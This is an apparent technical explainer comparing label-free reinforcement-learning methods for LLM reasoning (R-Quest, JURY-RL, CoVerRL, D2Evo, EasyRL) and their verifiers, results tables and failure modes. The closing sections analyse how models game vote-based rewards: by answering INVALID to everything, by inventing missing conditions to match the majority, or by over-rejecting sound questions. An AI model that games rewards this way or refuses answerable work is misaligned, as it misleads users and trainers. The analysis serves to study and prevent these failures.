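5. The solver trains on new questions as in R-Zero, with the same agreement filter and majority-vote pseudo-labels. A tenth of its training data comes from the original labelled set, so that it doesn't forget how to reject.

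R-Quest therefore still trains on votes and still rewards the proposer for questions that split them. The check only determines which questions reach the vote. The check is itself a vote among samples from one model, so it can miss a flaw that most samples miss. If each sample had a 30% chance of rejecting a flawed question, the question would still pass about 90% of the time. But the solver learned from labels to reject questions, whereas an ordinary vote can only amplify a tendency the model already has.

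#### Ten rounds on one model

On Qwen3-4B-Base, R-Quest averaged 51.92 over seven mathematics benchmarks after ten rounds, 5.75 points above the untrained model. R-Zero finished 11.57 points below it. The initial training on labelled questions added only 0.9 points, so most of R-Quest's gain came later.

The 17-point gap between R-Quest and R-Zero depends heavily on when they are compared. R-Zero peaked in the third round, only 2.82 points below R-Quest's final score.

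| Version | Best average in the first five rounds | Over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Full R-Quest | 51.64 | Best score in the last round |
| Without novelty feedback | 51.02 | Mild decline, still above the untrained model |
| Without validity feedback | 50.27 | Late collapse |
| Without either (R-Zero) | 49.10 | Collapse |
| Validity judge frozen after initial training | 49.93 | – |

The versions differ little over the first five rounds, and a repeat run could change their ranking. The longer runs give better evidence that validity feedback matters, because novelty feedback alone didn't prevent a collapse.

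From the fourth round on, GPT-5.6-Sol judged 94.5% to 97.5% of R-Quest's questions valid. The same model had labelled the solver's training data, so any type of flaw it overlooks would be missing from both the training labels and these percentages. R-Quest also leaves the problem of hard questions largely unsolved, since nearly half of its majority answers to valid questions were still wrong in the tenth round.

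### Checking votes by running code

Other methods check the answer instead of the question. Liao and colleagues add such a check to TTRL. A second model reads each sample and rewrites its calculation as a short Python program. If the program's output matches the sample's answer, the sample gets five votes instead of one.

If the three samples that answered 24 on the zeros question pass this check and the six that answered 20 fail, 24 wins by 15 votes to 6. But the program is meant to reproduce the sample's own steps, and a program that counts the multiples of 5 up to 100 prints 20. If all nine samples pass, 20 wins by 30 to 15. Similarly, a program that divides 120 km by an assumed 60 km/h confirms an arrival time of 11:00, while the sample that gives no time has no calculation to confirm. The check catches arithmetic slips well, but it can approve a wrong method or an invented condition.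 The second model also sees the question, so it may sometimes detect such a mistake, but the method doesn't require it to.

The method beat TTRL in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024 and from 73.0% to 74.6% on MATH-500. Giving verified samples extra votes changed the pseudo-label on 5% to 13% of questions, depending on the benchmark. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the verifying model judged only 73.2% of samples correctly, which helps explain why giving verified samples extra votes worked better than discarding unverified ones.

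A separate verifier helped some models more than others. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored only 16.7% on AIME 2024 when it checked its own samples. Qwen3-4B scored 39.8% when it checked its own samples and 40.0% with a separate verifier, compared with 36.4% for TTRL.

The largest gain came on the logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, where TTRL had lowered accuracy. Accuracy rose from 52.1% to 78.5% when a logic solver checked the samples. In the published example, the solver works from the characters' statements in the puzzle, so a mistaken deduction can fail the check even when many samples share it, provided the model translates the statements correctly.

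### Letting a proof decide

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter check, a formal proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. The model answers each question eight times, and the most common answer goes to three other models. One translates the question and this answer into a formal statement, another compares the statement with the original, and the third tries up to 16 times to prove it. If Lean accepts a proof, the matching answers earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0.

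Without a proof of the majority answer, the method uses a fallback reward that slightly penalises that answer and rewards each other answer according to its share of the remaining votes. The next table applies the published formula to two of the earlier ten-sample votes, assuming that no proof exists.

| Question | Answer | Samples | Advantage under a plain vote | Advantage under the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
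| Zeros | 20 | 6 | +0.82 | −0.02 |
| Zeros | 24 (correct) | 3 | −1.22 | +0.95 |
| Zeros | 21 | 1 | −1.22 | −2.70 |
| Train | 11:00 | 6 | +0.82 | −0.04 |
| Train | 10:30 | 2 | −1.22 | +1.64 |
| Train | 10:12 | 1 | −1.22 | −1.52 |
| Train | "cannot be determined" | 1 | −1.22 | −1.52 |

On the zeros question, the fallback turns a penalty for the correct answer into a reward. On the train question, it stops rewarding 11:00 but rewards another invented time, and it penalises the honest reply more than a plain vote does. A failed proof shows only that the system couldn't confirm the majority answer, and the fallback has no information about whether any other answer is better. In a run on Qwen2.5-7B, 78% to 85% of the groups with a wrong majority contained no correct sample.

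#### A proof of which question?

Lean checks the formal statement, so the method also depends on an accurate translation. On the training questions, 84.5% of the answers that passed matched the answer key. Chen and colleagues attribute most of the errors to translation, because Lean doesn't accept invalid proofs.

Wrong majorities may also become harder to catch during training. In the Qwen2.5-7B run, the share of majority answers that passed rose from 53.0% to 70.7%, while the share that were correct rose from 50.9% to 67.9%. If 84.5% of passing answers were correct throughout training, about 17% of wrong majorities passed at the start and 34% at the end. Training seems to have removed many of the mistakes the check could catch, so the ones it couldn't catch made up a larger share of those that remained.

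These figures come from questions with recorded answers. Flawed questions could produce misleading proofs in several ways:

- **Ambiguity.** A formal version of the March question must specify which end dates count. The translating model sees the winning answer, so it may choose the reading that makes 7 correct. Had 6 won the vote, another reading would have made 6 provable.
- **Missing conditions.** The translation might add a speed of 60 km/h to make 11:00 provable. The model that compares the two versions has instructions to reject such additions, but it could miss one.
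- **Contradictions.** In standard logic, any statement follows from contradictory premises. If the translation faithfully assumes a rectangle with sides of 3 and 4 and an area of 15, Lean can accept a proof that its diagonal is 5, √34 or any other number.

In the last case, even a perfect translation doesn't help. Before checking the answer, a system could try to prove that the conditions contradict each other, but JURY-RL doesn't do this.

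#### How much did the proofs improve training?

The researchers trained three models on 7,500 mathematics problems. The table gives average scores over nine benchmarks, which also cover coding and general knowledge.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |
| Majority vote | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| Proof, with the fallback | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
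| Proof, with zero reward if it fails | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
| Proof, with a majority-vote reward if it fails | 28.26 | 30.55 | 34.16 |

Proofs with the fallback came close to reference answers on all three models, but the table's last row casts doubt on small differences between methods. The method in that row rewards samples for matching the majority answer whether or not the proof succeeds, so by the published formulas its reward is identical to that of plain majority voting. Yet its average on Qwen2.5-7B was 7.26 points lower. The researchers interpret this as harm from rewarding unproved majorities, but that can't explain a difference between two identical rewards. Either something else differed between the runs, or results vary greatly from run to run. In both cases, a gain of two or three points over majority voting is weaker evidence than it appears.

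The method also slows training. At first, each step takes about 300 seconds instead of 100, but storing earlier verdicts reduces the extra time as answers start to repeat.

### A verifier that learns from the votes

Formal proofs aren't available for many subjects, so a learned verifier would be more widely useful. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains one model both to answer questions and to check answers. The model answers each question 32 times, then checks up to eight of the responses that gave the majority answer. The question stays in the training data only if more than half of these checks are positive.

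The verifier isn't an independent check on the votes, because the votes also supply its training labels. Training rewards the model for marking the majority answer correct and the least common answer incorrect. If the question about the train stayed in the data, the model would learn to approve 11:00 and might learn to reject "cannot be determined".

The verifier still improved. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, it went from filtering out about 22% of wrong samples to nearly 50%, while discarding only about 5% of correct ones. Pseudo-label accuracy rose from 75% to 88%, compared with about 70% under TTRL. The model's first answers were 3.8 points more accurate than TTRL's on average over four benchmarks, and the lead grew to 5.7 points when the model could check and revise its answers. When the verifier was not trained, the model's first answers on MATH500 were no better than TTRL's.

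A likely explanation is that most of the labels were right, so the model learned general signs of sound reasoning and could apply them to questions where the vote was wrong. Similarly, in ordinary vote training, correct labels on some questions can outweigh wrong ones on others. These signs should help with hard questions whose wrong answers contain visible mistakes, but they offer less protection on ill-posed questions if the model repeatedly learns from their pseudo-labels that filling in a missing condition is sound reasoning.

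### What can a small labelled set do?

A few questions with known answers can guide training without a verifier. In *D2Evo* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the solver selects labelled questions, called anchors, that are moderately difficult for it. The proposer sees an anchor and its solution, then writes a new question of similar difficulty. The solver trains on the anchors and the new questions together.

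After three rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 43.87 to 51.35 on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.91 for R-Zero. The system used about 1,400 anchors, but it needed labels for all 7,000 questions it chose them from in order to measure their difficulty. Training on the anchors alone gave 48.71, so the generated questions added 2.64 points. GPT-5.2 also checked the pseudo-labels of the generated questions, so it is hard to say how much of that gain came from the anchors' influence on the proposer.

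In *Easy Samples Are All You Need*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start with 2,000 easy labelled problems and then add 18,000 harder unlabelled ones. Their method, EasyRL, accepts an answer to an unlabelled problem if all the model's samples agree. If the samples differ only a little, the model reconsiders their answers and picks one. The remaining problems wait for a later round, and the labelled problems stay in training throughout. Three rounds raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 32.6 to 40.3. EMPO, which uses no labels, reached 38.5.

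EasyRL's selection rule has the same weakness as other vote filters. If 18 of 20 samples answered 11:00 to the train question, the rule would delay the question because the entropy of 0.39 exceeds the limit of 0.3. If later training raised the count to 19, the question could enter the data, and a unanimous vote would make 11:00 the label directly. EasyRL's labelled problems would do little to prevent this because they all have definite answers, like D2Evo's anchors. R-Quest's labelled set, however, rewards noticing a missing condition, because more than half of its questions are invalid.

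A developer can also use labels to decide when to stop training. Choosing R-Zero's third-round model instead of its tenth would have avoided a 14.5-point drop on the benchmarks, more than five times R-Quest's remaining lead. A test set of 200 questions has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it would detect a 14.5-point drop but could easily miss one of two or three points. A set that contains only sound questions could also miss a model's growing tendency to invent conditions. To detect that, the developer would need to include flawed questions and count how often the model rejects them.

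### Can rejection become the default answer?

A solver that always answered INVALID would earn the full majority-vote reward, as it would with any answer that fits every question. R-Quest prevents this by basing the reward for rejection on labels and leaving INVALID out of the ordinary votes.

Pan and colleagues saw a related failure when they combined TTRL with an existing method for checking and revising answers. The wrong answers in the data were much more varied than the right ones, and the verifier learned to reject nearly everything. After revision, accuracy fell from about 45% to almost zero. CoVerRL avoided this by using equal numbers of positive and negative examples and a different training algorithm.

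R-Quest's penalty of 0.5 discourages unnecessary rejection, but difficulty still affects what pays best. Suppose a question is sound with probability v, and the solver would answer it correctly with probability c if it is sound. Rejecting earns (1 − v) − 0.5v on average, while answering earns vc. Rejecting therefore pays better when

v < 1/(1.5 + c).

If the solver is sure to find any answer that exists, it should reject only when v is below 40%. If it has no chance of finding the answer, it should reject whenever v is below 67%. Without the penalty, it would do best to reject every question it couldn't solve unless it was certain the question was sound.

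The mixture of training questions also favours rejection. About 59% of them are invalid, so rejecting everything would earn an average reward of 0.38. A solver that couldn't tell valid from invalid questions would have to solve more than 92% of the valid ones to earn as much by answering everything.

R-Quest's solver rejects too many valid questions. The researchers tested it on 297 questions kept out of training, 121 of them valid. After ten rounds, it rejected 86.4% of the invalid questions, while R-Zero's solver never rejected more than 26.1%. They report that R-Quest's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on valid and invalid questions, was 72.9%. This implies that it accepted only 59.5% of the valid questions and rejected the other 49.

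Within the training loop, rejecting a sound question wastes a possible training example. If the rejected questions are mostly hard ones, the proposer also learns to avoid the questions that the solver could learn most from. The researchers didn't report how rejection varied with difficulty. The test questions came from R-Zero, so their flaws may be unusually hard to judge. The model doesn't seem to reject sound questions as often in ordinary school mathematics, since a version from the first five rounds scored 92.57% on GSM8K. But rejecting two in five sound questions would be a serious fault in a system that people use directly.

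A solver also can't use INVALID to signal that a sound question is too hard for it. Suppose seven of eight samples give wrong answers to such a question and the eighth answers INVALID. The rejection gets an advantage of −2.65 and each wrong answer gets +0.38, so training favours guessing. A separate reward of 0.3 for "I don't know" would give abstaining a higher expected reward than guessing whenever the chance of a correct answer was below 30%.

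This works only if the reward for answering depends on correctness. If it depended on votes, the solver would compare 0.3 with its chance of matching the majority. On the train question, 60% of samples answer 11:00, so the solver would still do better by inventing a speed.
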